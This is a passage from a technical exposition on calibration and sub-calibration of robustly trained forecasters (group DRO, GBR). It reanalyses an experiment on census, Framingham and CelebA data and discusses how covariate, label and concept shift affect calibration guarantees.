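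On the training data, the conditions on the weights together give $\sum_i(q_i-y_i)z_i=0$, which prevents the forecasts from being too extreme overall. On new records, an overfitted regression's forecasts usually are too extreme. If it forecasts 90% for half the people and 10% for the other half when the right figures are 80% and 20%, then $A=0.05$. With $c=0.5$, people lose 0.10 on average, compared with an expected loss of 0.05 based on the forecasts.

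In *From Data to Decisions*, Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2017) study the general problem of "out-of-sample disappointment", where the actual expected cost of a decision exceeds the predicted cost. They note that test results often disappoint even when the training and test data come from the same distribution, which decision analysts call the "optimizer's curse".

They propose predicting the cost under the worst distribution within a Kullback–Leibler divergence $r$ of the training sample. They prove that this adds the least to the predicted cost among all methods whose probability of disappointment falls exponentially at the rate $r$ as the sample grows. It adds roughly $\sqrt{2r}$ times the standard deviation of the cost. For a 5% chance of disappointment with 662 records and a standard deviation of 0.3, that would be about 0.029, though this is only a rough guide because the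 theory concerns large samples.

Group DRO does not allow for sampling error. It takes the worst of several training samples but treats each one as if it were the whole population. This gives people in a neglected group some protection, but any of the samples may still be unrepresentative by chance.

### The largest of many noisy estimates

The calibration gap is the largest of several averages, so sampling error in the test data biases its estimate upwards. If the gap were a single average, this error would be zero on average.

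Suppose 50 groups have 900 test cases each, the actual loss minus the stated risk has a standard deviation of 0.3, and the true gap is zero in every group. The estimate for each group has a standard error of $0.3/\sqrt{900}=0.01$. About half of the estimates are above zero by chance, and the evaluator reports the highest. The largest of 50 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so the reported gap averages about 0.022. The forecaster looks sub-calibrated only if all 50 estimates are zero or less, which has a probability below one in a quadrillion.

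With two groups instead of fifty, the average would be about 0.006. The bias also depends on how close the groups' true gaps are. If one group has a true gap of 0.05 and the other 49 have none, that group almost always has the largest estimate, and the bias nearly disappears.

This bias alone can make test results look worse than training results. Suppose each group has 3,600 training cases and 900 test cases from the same distribution, and the forecaster was not fitted to either sample. The estimated gap still averages 0.011 on the training data and 0.022 on the test data.

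Evaluators can allow for chance by accepting small positive estimates. With 50 groups, the largest estimate exceeds 3.1 standard errors only about 5% of the time when all the true gaps are zero, so evaluators here would accept any estimate up to 0.031. Höltgen suggests a similar allowance, which widens a single forecast $p$ to the range from $p-\epsilon$ to $p+\epsilon$ and shrinks $\epsilon$ as the number of cases grows.

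Noise can also work in the opposite direction for a GBR forecast. Suppose the true chance of having a job is 50% in every state, and each state's regression estimates it with a standard error of 5 percentage points. On average, the lowest of the fifty estimates is about 39% and the highest about 61%. With $c=0.5$, the stated risk is about 0.31, while the actual loss is 0.25. Noise in the fitted models widens the forecast, which adds a safety margin that the true probabilities would not provide. A GBR forecast made from samples can therefore pass a test of sub-calibration partly because its estimates are poor.

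### Seven forecasters on three datasets

Fröhlich and Williamson compared training and test results in a 2024 experiment. They used simple linear models so that the details of training would not obscure the comparison. Each forecaster turned a weighted sum of the features into a probability, as logistic regression does.

The pooled forecaster is an ordinary logistic regression fitted to all the training records. Five others use group DRO. DRO(log) uses the log-loss, while DRO(0.1), DRO(0.3), DRO(0.7) and DRO(0.9) use the asymmetric Brier score with $c$ equal to the number in the name. The seventh is the GBR forecast, which uses one logistic regression per group.

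Group DRO training alternates between two steps. The program first adjusts the forecaster for 500 steps to reduce a weighted average of the group losses. It then multiplies each group's weight by an exponential factor that grows with the group's loss, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. If one group has a loss of 0.2 and another has 0.1, the first gains about 1% on the second in each round. The program runs 2,000 rounds. (The printed formula has a minus sign that would shift weight towards the easiest groups. This is probably a misprint, since the trained forecasters behave as group DRO should.)

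They evaluated all seven on the cost-sensitive loss with $c$ = 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9. A miss counts nine times as much as a false alarm when $c=0.1$, and one ninth as much when $c=0.9$.

The census records have 20 features per person, and the models also use the product of every pair of features, so they have at least 210 weights. The Framingham data come from a long-running heart study, and the task is to predict heart disease within ten years. For CelebA, a pre-trained image network turns each photograph into 2,048 numbers, which a standard method reduces to 100. The task is to tell whether the person wears earrings.

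| Dataset | Groups | Smallest group | Weights per model | Average rise in IP score from training to test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 50 states | Wyoming, 4,552 records in all | about 210 | 0.0011 |
| Framingham | 2 age groups | over 60: 662 training, 166 test | about 120 | 0.0108 |
| CelebA | 2 gender groups | 32,064 training in each; male: 7,715 test | 100 | 0.0024 |

The last column averages over the seven forecasters and four values of $c$. The test score is higher than the training score in 72 of the 84 comparisons, and the increase is by far the largest for Framingham, where the older group has only five or six training records per weight. We should expect this pattern from overfitting. In the census data, even Wyoming has many more records per weight than the older Framingham group.

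The pattern within the datasets also suggests overfitting. In seven of the 12 combinations of dataset and $c$, the forecaster with the largest rise is the one whose training loss was designed for that $c$, whereas chance alone would give fewer than two. For example, the two largest rises on the census data are both 0.0052, for DRO(0.3) at $c=0.3$ and DRO(0.7) at $c=0.7$. The 12 combinations are not independent, because they share records and forecasters.

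### Changes in the ranking

The following table shows the IP scores at $c=0.9$, where lower is better.

| Forecaster | Census, training | Census, test | Framingham, training | Framingham, test | CelebA, training | CelebA, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.0715 | 0.0709 | 0.0492 | 0.0705 | 0.0308 | 0.0326 |
| DRO(log) | 0.0637 | 0.0632 | 0.0507 | 0.0633 | 0.0306 | 0.0324 |
| DRO(0.1) | 0.0769 | 0.0779 | 0.0666 | 0.0916 | 0.0310 | 0.0326 |
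| DRO(0.3) | 0.0748 | 0.0743 | 0.0586 | 0.0771 | 0.0306 | 0.0324 |
| DRO(0.7) | 0.0589 | 0.0593 | 0.0491 | 0.0536 | 0.0306 | 0.0323 |
| DRO(0.9) | 0.0574 | 0.0579 | 0.0530 | 0.0886 | 0.0302 | 0.0324 |
| GBR | 0.0614 | 0.0609 | 0.0497 | 0.0482 | 0.0306 | 0.0322 |

On the census data, the order of the seven forecasters is the same in both samples. It is also the same at $c=0.1$ and $c=0.3$, apart from ties, and at $c=0.7$ only two pairs of adjacent forecasters swap places. For each of the four values of $c$, the forecaster trained for that value has the best score at it in both samples.

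The Framingham ranking changes much more. Pooled training is second on the training data, with a score of 0.0492, but fourth on the test data, with 0.0705. GBR moves from third to first, and its score improves from 0.0497 to 0.0482. The score of DRO(0.9), the forecaster designed for this loss, increases the most, and it ranks second from last on the test data.

But these changes depend on very few patients. At $c=0.9$ every loss is a multiple of 0.1, so an average over the 166 older test records must be a multiple of $0.1/166$. All seven test scores are such multiples to the four decimals given, which would be very unlikely if the younger patients had determined them, so the older patients probably did. If so, the total losses of pooled training and GBR on the older patients differ by at least 3.7, about the loss from four false alarms. Even in the most favourable case, where GBR raises no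 false alarms and pooled training raises four, the difference is only about two standard errors. It is also one of the most striking among dozens of possible comparisons.

Half of the Framingham records are of people who developed heart disease, because Fröhlich and Williamson balanced the data. Someone who never predicted heart disease would have a worst-case loss of 0.0506 on the test data at $c=0.9$. Six of the seven forecasters do worse than this, and GBR does slightly better. GBR avoids false alarms because, at $c=0.9$, a person who follows its forecast predicts heart disease only if the regressions for older and younger patients both give a probability of at least about 0.89. An overconfident regression for the older patients therefore can't cause a false alarm on its own.

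GBR also has the best test score on CelebA at $c=0.9$, 0.0322. Among the 12,247 test photographs in the non-male group, 3,943 show earrings, so someone who never predicted earrings would also score $0.1\times3{,}943/12{,}247=0.0322$. The other six forecasters are within 0.0004 of this score. GBR's wins at $c=0.9$ are therefore little evidence of its ability to forecast. Its third win on test data, on Framingham at $c=0.7$, is clearer, with a score of 0.1376 against 0.1524 for the next best.

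The most convincing result about scores is for CelebA at $c=0.1$. DRO(0.1) has a test score of 0.0672, compared with 0.0774 for pooled training and 0.0886 for DRO(log). The scores on the training data are nearly the same, and the differences are much larger than the standard errors, which are at most about 0.003. Robust training on the wrong loss, DRO(log), did worse here than ordinary pooled training, as the theory of the training loss would suggest.

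DRO(0.1) has a different problem on Framingham, where it does poorly even on the training data. Its training score at $c=0.1$ is 0.0662, the worst of the seven, although it was designed for this loss. Always predicting heart disease would score about 0.050 on the same records. Neither overfitting nor shift can explain a poor training score. Fröhlich and Williamson warn that the asymmetric loss may not be convex, so training may have stopped at a poor set of weights.

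### Calibration results

Fröhlich and Williamson call the differences in score rather small and the differences in calibration comparatively drastic. For each dataset, they plot the calibration gap over all cases, the average gap among cases with a positive recommendation (such as "has a job"), and the average gap among cases with a negative one.

GBR is sub-calibrated in almost all cases on both training and test data, while the other forecasters often understate the loss. Forecasters trained for a small $c$ tend to be better calibrated when the evaluator uses a small $c$ and worst calibrated when the evaluator uses a large $c$. The reverse holds for forecasters trained for a large $c$. For pooled training and DRO(log), the effect of the evaluator's $c$ depends on the dataset.

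The charts don't give the bars' values, but their scales roughly indicate them. For positive recommendations, the highest axis label is 0.10 for the census training data and 0.13 for the test data. The highest labels are 0.15 and 0.25 for Framingham, and 0.6 and 0.8 for CelebA. For all cases together, no axis label is above 0.06.

The large gap on CelebA may come from very few photographs. When a forecaster recommends "earrings", the loss minus the stated risk is $c(q-Y)$ for a single-number forecast, which can't average more than $c$. A gap near 0.8 is therefore possible only at $c=0.9$, where the forecaster recommends "earrings" only if it gives them a probability above 90%. It also requires that almost nobody with that recommendation in one of the groups wears earrings. This is most likely among men, since only 182 of the 7,715 men in the test photographs wear them. Such confident forecasts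 are probably rare for men, so a handful of errors could produce the whole gap. The gap over all cases stays small because these errors are a tiny share of the total.

Unlike the gaps on the test data, the positive gaps on the training data can't be due to overfitting, because reusing the training data normally makes a forecaster look better than it is. In the two-group datasets, the bias from taking a maximum is also small on the training data, at least where the recommendation is common. The cause must be either the conflict between robust training and calibration or the limits of a linear model. The experiment can't separate them, because all the forecasters are linear and pooled training, which doesn't use the worst case, also understates the loss.

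The bias from taking a maximum makes GBR's result stronger than it looks. A forecaster with true gaps of zero in all fifty states would almost certainly show a positive gap, so GBR must have had some margin. Part of this margin comes from real differences between the states and part from noise in the fifty regressions. Fröhlich and Williamson call their method of estimating the GBR forecast naive.

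The margin also leads to higher losses. On the census test data at $c=0.3$, people who follow the GBR forecast have a worst-case loss of 0.1267, about a fifth higher than the 0.1050 for DRO(0.3), although their losses rarely exceed the stated risk.

### How the three datasets were split

For Framingham, Fröhlich and Williamson chose 20% of the records at random as the test data. The training and test populations are therefore the same, so the differences between the two sets of scores, however large, are a sampling gap and not evidence of distribution shift.

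Another problem with the split is that the data were balanced before it. One outcome was originally much rarer than the other, and the balancing program made them equally common by copying records of the rarer one. The counts show that balancing came first. Exactly half of the older group's records are positive (414 of 828), but the training data have 330 positive records out of 662 and the test data have 84 out of 166. If the program had balanced each part separately, each would have been exactly half positive. The younger group fits the same pattern if its test data have 1,273 records, as a 20% split implies, and not the printed 1,237.

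Copies of the same patient can therefore appear in both samples. The copied patients are presumably those who developed heart disease, although the paper describes not developing it as the rare outcome. If one patient in five had the disease before balancing, about 96% of the positive test records would have at least one copy in the training data. The test data would then be only partly new to the forecasters, and the 84 positive records of older patients would come from far fewer than 84 people.

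The scores fit this explanation. They rise from training to test data by an average of 0.003 at $c=0.1$ and 0.004 at $c=0.3$, but by 0.020 at $c=0.7$ and 0.017 at $c=0.9$. When $c$ is low, the errors that count most are misses, which concern patients with heart disease, and most of those in the test data would have copies in the training data. When $c$ is high, false alarms count most, and these concern healthy patients who are not in the training data. Chance could also have produced this pattern, because so few older patients determine the scores. But if copying is the cause, the true sampling gap at low $c$ is larger than the published one.

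Balancing also sets the frequency of heart disease at one half in both the training and test data. Because this frequency is artificial, the test data can't show how well the forecasts would do on a real population of patients.

The CelebA photographs came from the dataset's own split, with the training photographs limited to the first 501 batches of 64 in each group. Among men, 480 of the 32,064 training photographs show earrings, or 1.5%, compared with 2.4% of the test photographs. This difference is more than four standard errors, so it would be very unlikely if all the photographs were independent draws from one population. They are not fully independent, because many celebrities appear in several photographs, and the first 501 batches may not be a random selection. The CelebA results may therefore include a small shift. With $c=0.1$ and unchanged forecasts, this rise could by itself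 add about 0.008 to the average loss minus the stated risk among men with a "no earrings" recommendation.

For the census, Fröhlich and Williamson say that every state has a training set and a test set, but they don't say how they divided the records. Both sets come from the 2018 survey, which rules out a change between years, and the small differences in score are consistent with a random split. Fröhlich and Williamson also ignored the survey's weights, which correct for some kinds of people being more likely to be in the data than others. This affects both sets in the same way, so it doesn't explain the differences between them, but it means the results describe the survey records and not the residents of each state.

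The published scores have no standard errors, and each dataset has only one split. This is enough to support Fröhlich and Williamson's claim, because they ask readers to treat the experiments only as examples of what can happen. But the scores can't establish how often robust forecasters understate losses on new data, or which of the seven forecasters would do best on another heart study. Fröhlich and Williamson list the difference between training and test results among the open problems. They suggest building a set of distributions around the training sample that is large enough to make sub-calibration likely in the population. This would combine their approach with the kind of allowance that Van Parys and colleagues derive.

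Later work has added more to the theory than to this experiment. Fröhlich's dissertation, *Imprecise Probabilities in Machine Learning* (2025), includes the same framework for scores and calibration. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* derives a similar result theoretically, that good scores and calibration can diverge for set forecasts. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) reports experiments comparing using forecasts cautiously with simply trusting them. When the test data come from the same distribution as the training data, trusting the forecasts can give better results, because caution sacrifices some performance and brings little benefit. The paper calls this an "optimistic regime" that often doesn't last in practice.

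A stronger test of the 2024 results would repeat the random split many times and report how much the scores vary. For the Framingham data, it would also split the patients before copying any records, so that no patient appears in both samples.

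## What a change of population does to a calibration result

People usually apply a forecaster to a population that differs from the one its test data came from. The effect on a calibration result depends on whether the populations differ in how common each kind of case is, how common the event is, or how the event depends on the features. Sub-calibration under a set of distributions gives some protection because it also holds under every mixture of them. For populations that are not mixtures, the error is only bounded, and the bound is looser for populations further from the set.

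### A changed mix of cases

Suppose a forecaster states a 50% chance of rain whenever the air pressure falls. Half of these days are in summer, when the chance is 30%, and half are in winter, when it is 70%, so the forecaster is calibrated. If summer days later make up 80% of the days with falling pressure, the frequency of rain among them drops to

$$0.8\times0.3+0.2\times0.7=0.38.$$

Summer days and winter days each have the same chance of rain as before. Statisticians call this covariate shift, which means that the features change in frequency but cases with the same features keep the same chance of the event.

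The same shift makes the forecast too optimistic for some users and too pessimistic for others, depending on their costs. With $c=0.4$, people carry an umbrella and their average loss is $0.4\times0.62=0.248$, above the stated risk of 0.20. With $c=0.6$, they leave it at home and their average loss is $0.4\times0.38=0.152$, below the same stated risk.

A forecaster who stated 30% in summer and 70% in winter would stay calibrated under any mix of seasons. A change in the mix harms calibration only where a forecaster gives similar forecasts to cases with different chances, and an average over the old test data can hide such errors. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured such unevenness in *TabReliBench* on 81 datasets with numerical outcomes. They counted how often 90% prediction intervals contained the outcome, first among all test cases and then within a band of cases chosen for poor coverage.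 Every model had lower coverage in the band, although the difference was small for three of the best models. The lower figure would be the relevant one for a population made up mostly of such cases.

### A changed base rate

The event can also become more or less common while the features typical of each outcome stay the same, which is called label shift. For example, a disease may become rarer although patients who have it look the same as before.

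Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. The odds of the event for a case with features $x$ are the base-rate odds multiplied by how much more often $x$ occurs with the event than without it. Label shift leaves that second factor alone. If the base rate moves from $\pi$ to $\pi'$, a forecast $q$ that was correct for cases with these features should become $q'$, where

$$\frac{q'}{1-q'}=\frac{q}{1-q}\times\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}.$$

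A forecast of 80% has odds of 4. If the base rate falls from 50% to 20%, the base-rate odds fall from 1 to 1/4. Dividing the forecast's odds by the same factor of 4 gives odds of 1, so the correct forecast is now 50%. Recording more features beforehand wouldn't have prevented this error, because even a perfect forecast for the old population is wrong in the new one.

Half the records in the balanced Framingham data have heart disease, so this shift would occur as soon as a hospital used the forecasts. If the true rate were one in five, a patient with a forecast of 80% would have a 50% chance of the disease, and one with a forecast of 20% would have about a 6% chance. With $c=0.5$, the stated risk is 0.10 for both. The actual average loss would be 0.25 for the first patient and 0.03 for the second, so the forecasts would understate the loss among people sent for check-ups and overstate it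 among those sent home.

### A changed relation between features and outcome

The third possibility, often called concept shift, is that people with the same recorded features now have a different chance of the event. Suppose 80% of people of a certain age and education had jobs in 2018, but only 65% of such people have jobs after a pandemic. With $c=0.5$ the stated risk is still 0.10, but the average loss is now 0.175.

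An evaluator can't detect this change by reweighting the old records. The weights can make the ages and education levels match those of the new population, but 80% of the people of this age and education in the sample still had jobs. If the features are as common as before, even a complete list of the new population's features wouldn't show the change. Only outcomes from the new population, or outside knowledge about the pandemic, would reveal it.

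Real changes often combine several kinds of shift. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), which studies how to detect harmful shift, divides the records of a Portuguese bank's telephone sales at September 2008, when Lehman Brothers collapsed. Interest rates and consumer confidence, both features in the data, moved abruptly afterwards. Customers with the same job and bank balance may also have become less willing to accept an offer. Another split separates US states, which differ in industries and education levels.

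If nobody records the groups, a change in their mix can look like a changed relation. In an equal mixture of countries A and B, the chance of rain on a sunny day is about 6%. If nine days in ten come from B, it is 11%. Someone who sees only the sky would conclude that sunny days had become wetter, although neither country's weather has changed. Group DRO's data models are built for such changes. In *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026), each group consists of patients who have had the same combination of medical tests, and the mix may change as doctors order different tests.

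### New mixtures of the same groups

Write $Z=\ell(a^*(X),Y)-r(X)$ for the actual loss minus the stated risk. If the new population $P'$ contains a share $\lambda_g$ of each group $g$, then

$$\mathbb E_{P'}[Z]=\sum_g\lambda_g\,\mathbb E_{P_g}[Z]\ \le\ \max_g\,\mathbb E_{P_g}[Z].$$

If a forecaster is sub-calibrated under the original set, the maximum is zero or less, so the forecaster is also sub-calibrated in the new population. The same proof works for cases with a particular recommendation, with $\mathbf 1_BZ$ in place of $Z$. This holds because adding mixtures to a set never changes its upper expectation, as Fröhlich and Williamson note.

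The GBR forecast overstates the loss by at least 0.001 in both country A and country B, and therefore in every mixture of the two. The pooled forecaster was calibrated for an equal mixture, and it understates the loss by about 0.008 if nine days in ten come from B.

Robust training limits the loss, which is a different guarantee from calibration. People who follow the best robust forecast at $c=0.1$ lose at most 0.029 a day in any mixture of A and B, but the forecasts understate their loss by 0.018 times B's share of the days. An engineer who wants the stated risks to remain valid in a new mixture has to check sub-calibration in every group.

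The two guarantees can also come apart in the other direction. Suppose a new country has A's chances of rain but sunny skies on 80% of days. This is not a mixture of A and B, in which at most 60% of days are sunny. People who follow the same robust forecast now lose

$$0.8\times0.045+0.2\times0.005=0.037$$

a day, more than the promised 0.029. Their average stated risk is also 0.037, because the forecasts are A's own conditional probabilities. The limit on the loss has failed, but the forecasts are still calibrated.

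The GBR forecast is also protected against such changes. For each value of the features, its stated risk covers every conditional probability in the set. It therefore stays sub-calibrated however common each kind of case is, as long as the chance of the event for each kind lies within the stated interval. A GBR forecast built from fitted regressions has less protection, because it may be badly wrong for cases that were rare in the old data, and those cases may be common in the new population.

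The engineer's choice of groups determines which changes count as new mixtures. The four CelebA groups in the experiment by Sagawa and colleagues combine hair colour (the outcome) with gender. Mixtures of these groups include every possible base rate of blond hair, so sub-calibration under the set would cover label shift too. Such sub-calibration would also be very hard to achieve. In a group where the event never happens, every positive recommendation is a false alarm. With $c=0.5$ and a forecast of 80%, the loss is 0.5 against a stated risk of 0.10. A forecaster that states single probabilities can be sub-calibrated for positive recommendations in such a group only if it makes none there.

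### Populations outside the set

Suppose the new population $P'$ is not a mixture of the groups, and let $P$ be the mixture nearest to it. Their total variation distance, as Simeone and Romano (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI*, define it, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities they give to each case:

$$d=\frac12\sum_\omega|P'(\omega)-P(\omega)|.$$

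This matches the earlier definition and is also the amount of probability that has to move to turn $P$ into $P'$.

Let $m$ and $M$ be the smallest and largest possible values of $Z$. Moving an amount $d$ of probability raises the average of $Z$ most if it all moves from cases where $Z=m$ to cases where $Z=M$. So

$$\mathbb E_{P'}[Z]\ \le\ \mathbb E_P[Z]+d\,(M-m)\ \le\ d\,(M-m),$$

where the last step uses sub-calibration under the original set. The average loss can exceed the stated risk by at most the distance to the nearest mixture times the range of $Z$.

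In the earlier umbrella example, with $c=0.1$ and a chance of rain between 5% and 15%, the recommended action under the forecast "0.05 to 0.15" is to carry an umbrella, and the stated risk is 0.095. Suppose the climate becomes drier and the chance of rain falls to 1%. The nearest member of the set is 5%, so $d=0.04$. The loss is either 0 or 0.1, a range of 0.1, so the average loss can exceed the stated risk by at most $0.04\times0.1=0.004$. The actual average loss is $0.1\times0.99=0.099$, which exceeds the stated risk by this maximum.

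The bound does not depend on direction. If the chance of rain rose to 25% instead, the distance would be 0.10 and the limit 0.010, but people with umbrellas would lose only 0.075 a day, so the forecast would overstate their loss.

With features, the bound can be too loose to be useful. The total variation distance between the countries is 0.5, mostly because B is much cloudier, and the range of $Z$ is 0.9, so the bound on the excess is 0.45. When A's forecast, which is calibrated in A, is applied in B, the actual excess is 0.018.

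For yes-or-no events a sharper calculation is possible, because the mix of features does no harm on its own if the chances stay within the stated interval. On umbrella days, each percentage point by which the chance of rain falls below the lower end of the interval adds $c$ points to the excess loss. On other days, each point by which it rises above the upper end adds $1-c$. In B, A's forecast is ten points too high on cloudy days and ten points too low on sunny days, which gives

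$$0.9\times0.1\times0.10+0.1\times0.9\times0.10=0.018.$$

This is exact, but it requires the chances of rain in the new country, which an evaluator can estimate only from outcomes there.

### The true set and its sample

The guarantees for mixtures and for nearby populations both assume sub-calibration under the true distributions, so sub-calibration on the training or test data model is not enough. Suppose the driest town in the umbrella example has a true chance of rain of 5%, but it rained there on 8 of the 100 recorded days. Chance alone would produce 8 or more rainy days about one time in eight. A forecaster who relies on this record states "0.08 to 0.15", with a risk of 0.092, and is exactly calibrated on the sample. The true average loss in that town is 0.095, so the forecasts understate it by 0.003 even before the population changes. When the chance of rain falls to 1%, they understate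 it by 0.007, of which 0.003 comes from sampling error and 0.004 from the shift.

If the true calibration gap under the original set is $G$, the excess loss in the new population is at most $G+d\,(M-m)$. An evaluator can only estimate $G$, and for small groups the uncertainty in that estimate may be larger than the effect of a moderate shift.

Measuring the distance from the sample instead doesn't solve the problem. If a feature such as blood pressure varies continuously, the sample puts all its probability on a finite set of records that have probability zero in the population. The total variation distance between the two is therefore 1, even though the sample came from that population.

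Other distances treat similar cases as close. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, use the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that cases have to move to turn one distribution into another. If every patient's blood pressure rises by one unit, the Wasserstein distance is small and the total variation distance may be large. Li and colleagues study robust training against every distribution within a radius $r$ of the original one. They bound the excess loss in the new population, meaning the loss above the best that anyone could achieve there. Their bound has the form

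$$L\times(\text{distance from the new population to the set})+\text{a cost that grows with }r+\text{a remainder}.$$

$L$ limits how quickly the loss can change as a case changes, and the remainder includes sampling error. For ordinary training, the first term contains the whole distance between the old and new populations, and an example shows that this linear dependence can't be improved. A larger radius brings the set closer to the new population but makes training more cautious.

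Here, as in the bound on calibration, the damage depends on the distance to the nearest distribution in the set. But this result concerns excess loss, so it doesn't limit how wrong the stated risks can be. Its assumption of gradual change also fails for the umbrella decision, where a tiny change in the features can push the forecast past $c$ and change the action. Li and colleagues add that reliable learning is generally impossible without information about the shift. An engineer needs some idea of the size or direction of the change to choose $r$.

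### Image classifiers

The bounds limit the effect a shift can have but don't show its usual effect. According to *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026), Ovadia and colleagues showed in 2019 that calibration gets worse under shift even where accuracy partly holds up. The base-rate formula shows one way this can happen. If the base rate falls from 50% to 20%, a forecast of 90% should become 69%. At $c=0.5$ both forecasts lead to the same decision, but the average loss is about 0.154, while the stated risk is 0.05. Someone who monitored only the decisions could therefore miss most of the harm caused by the shift.

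Much of the work that followed used artificial changes, such as blurring the test photographs. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, used natural ones. They trained 420 models on eight tasks and tested each on its original population and on at least one other:

| Task | Original population | New population |
|---|---|---|
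| Breast density from mammograms | one type of scanner | five other scanners, and a second image type from the first |
| Diabetic eye disease | one large US collection | collections from France and India |
| Disease in chest X-rays | one database | a different database |
| Cancer in tissue slides | three hospitals | two other hospitals |
| Animals in camera-trap photographs | some locations | other locations |
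| Objects in photographs (two tasks) | some subtypes of each class | other subtypes |
| Objects in images | photographs | clip art, sketches, paintings and other types |

Roschewitz and colleagues measured calibration by the Brier score and by a version of ECE for several classes, which compares the probability of the model's top choice with how often that choice is right. They compared ordinary training with methods that discourage confidence, such as label smoothing, which trains the model towards a probability slightly below 100% for the correct class. Without correction after training, label smoothing combined with a penalty on confident forecasts had the lowest ECE under shift in seven of the eight tasks. On the two tasks with new subtypes, its ECE was half that of ordinary training.

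Better calibration in the new population often came with worse calibration in the original one. This trade-off appeared on five of the eight datasets, most clearly for corrections that use some unrelated images labeled with equal probabilities for all classes. A simple example suggests why. If a model's top choice is right 90% of the time in the original population and 75% of the time in the new one, a forecaster who always states 90% has a calibration error of 0 points in the original population and 15 in the new one. A forecaster who always states 80% has errors of 10 and 5 points. Stating lower confidence therefore helps if the shift makes the task harder, but it worsens calibration while the population stays the same.

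Pretraining on large image collections improved calibration in both populations, but among models trained from scratch, larger ones tended to be worse calibrated. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* cites earlier work by Wiles and colleagues in which larger models and larger pretraining collections both tended to help. The results agree about pretraining. Roschewitz and colleagues compared models of the same design with and without pretraining, and they attribute the improvement to pretraining alone.

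Some individual results under shift are less precise than those on the original populations. The mammogram task has 52,975 test images from the original scanner but only 498 from one of the others. With ten equally full bins and an accuracy of 80%, chance alone would give a perfectly calibrated model an ECE of about 0.045 on the small set, compared with 0.004 on the large one. Averaging over six shifted test sets reduces the small set's effect but doesn't remove the upward bias in ECE.

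Severe shifts produce calibration errors too large to be due to chance. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) reports ECE above 55% for models trained on photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and tested on sketches of the same kinds of objects. If the models were overconfident throughout, their average confidence exceeded their accuracy by more than 55 percentage points, so they were right less than 45% of the time. The paper's correction often brought the error below 15%, which is still large for anyone who uses the forecasts to set a budget.

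### Tables of data and later questions

Many studies of shift in tabular data, such as census and hospital records, report accuracy and related measures. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) used such measures to test several models on nine datasets with shifts. TabPFN is a neural network pretrained on many artificial datasets. It makes predictions for a new dataset directly from that dataset's labelled examples.

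Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, simulated a change in the mix of groups with no change within any group. Two large groups each supplied 45% of the training data and two small groups each supplied 5%, but all four were equally common in the test data. TabPFN's average accuracy over the groups was about 66%, but only about 31% in the worst group.

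A result this low can imply a calibration gap even though the study measured accuracy. For a yes-or-no event with $c=0.5$, the average loss is half the error rate, so 31% accuracy means a loss of 0.345. The stated risk of a single-number forecast is at most 0.25. If the simulated outcome had two classes, TabPFN would therefore have understated the loss in that group by at least 0.095, whatever probabilities it gave.

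Kim and colleagues then applied group DRO to a small part of the network, with groups estimated from the data. In the prediction for a typical case from a small group, labelled examples from the same group carried 23% of the weight before this step and 56% after it. Worst-group accuracy rose substantially on average over five real benchmarks and also improved on census data about income. Putting more weight on similar cases should also improve the stated probabilities, but accuracy figures aren't enough to confirm that.

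Group DRO gives less protection when a group itself changes, as the distance bound would suggest. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tested this on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures with land or water in the background, by changing which species made up the minority group. With corrected labels, group DRO did worse after the change than before it. The paper's remedy is to guard against changes within each group as well as changes in the mix of groups, which enlarges the set of distributions.

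In *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025), robust training that ignores groups sometimes did worse than ordinary training, with accuracy close to zero in the worst group. Group DRO only partly corrected this. The experiments include census records with a shift in education.

The training text of a language model that forecasts events may contain the answers to older questions, so good calibration on those questions has the same weakness as good calibration on training records. Questions resolved after the training text ends avoid this problem, but they concern a later period and perhaps a different mix of topics. If calibration is worse on them, the cause could be memorised answers to the old questions, a real change in the world or sampling error. With 200 later questions and $c=0.5$, the standard error of the difference between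 the average loss and the stated risk can be as high as 0.018.

The following table shows which of these experiments tested robustly trained forecasters and what they measured.

| Study | Change between training and test | Robustly trained forecasters | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fröhlich and Williamson | none intended | yes | loss and calibration |
| Roschewitz and colleagues | scanner, hospital, place, image type | no | calibration and Brier score |
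| *TabReliBench* | none, random splits | no | accuracy, scores and calibration |
| Kim and colleagues | mix of groups | yes | accuracy |
| *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* | make-up of the minority group | yes | accuracy |
| *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* | education, among others | yes | accuracy |

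None of the six papers measured the calibration of robustly trained forecasters in a deliberately changed population. Results for image classifiers show that real shifts can seriously damage calibration, but assuming the damage would be the same size for group DRO would be a guess.

### When shift changes the ranking

A change of population may make every forecaster worse without changing which one is best. When forecasters are ranked by loss, whether the best one stays ahead of another depends on the cases where the two recommend different actions, since both incur the same loss in all other cases.

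Suppose forecaster F recommends an umbrella on some days when forecaster G does not. If the chance of rain on these days is $p$, F's average loss minus G's is

$$c(1-p)-(1-c)p=c-p.$$

F is better on these days if $p$, the frequency of rain on them, is above $c$. If the two forecasters never disagree in the opposite direction, their ranking changes only when $p$ crosses $c$. Making these days more or less common changes how much better one forecaster is, but not which one is better.

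This explains why the ranking of the two robust forecasters reverses between countries A and B at $c=0.1$. On sunny days, the forecaster trained on the log-loss recommends an umbrella and the one trained for the umbrella loss doesn't. The chance of rain on those days is below $c$ in A and above it in B. If we mix the two countries, the chance of rain equals $c$, and the ranking changes, when one seventh of the days come from A.

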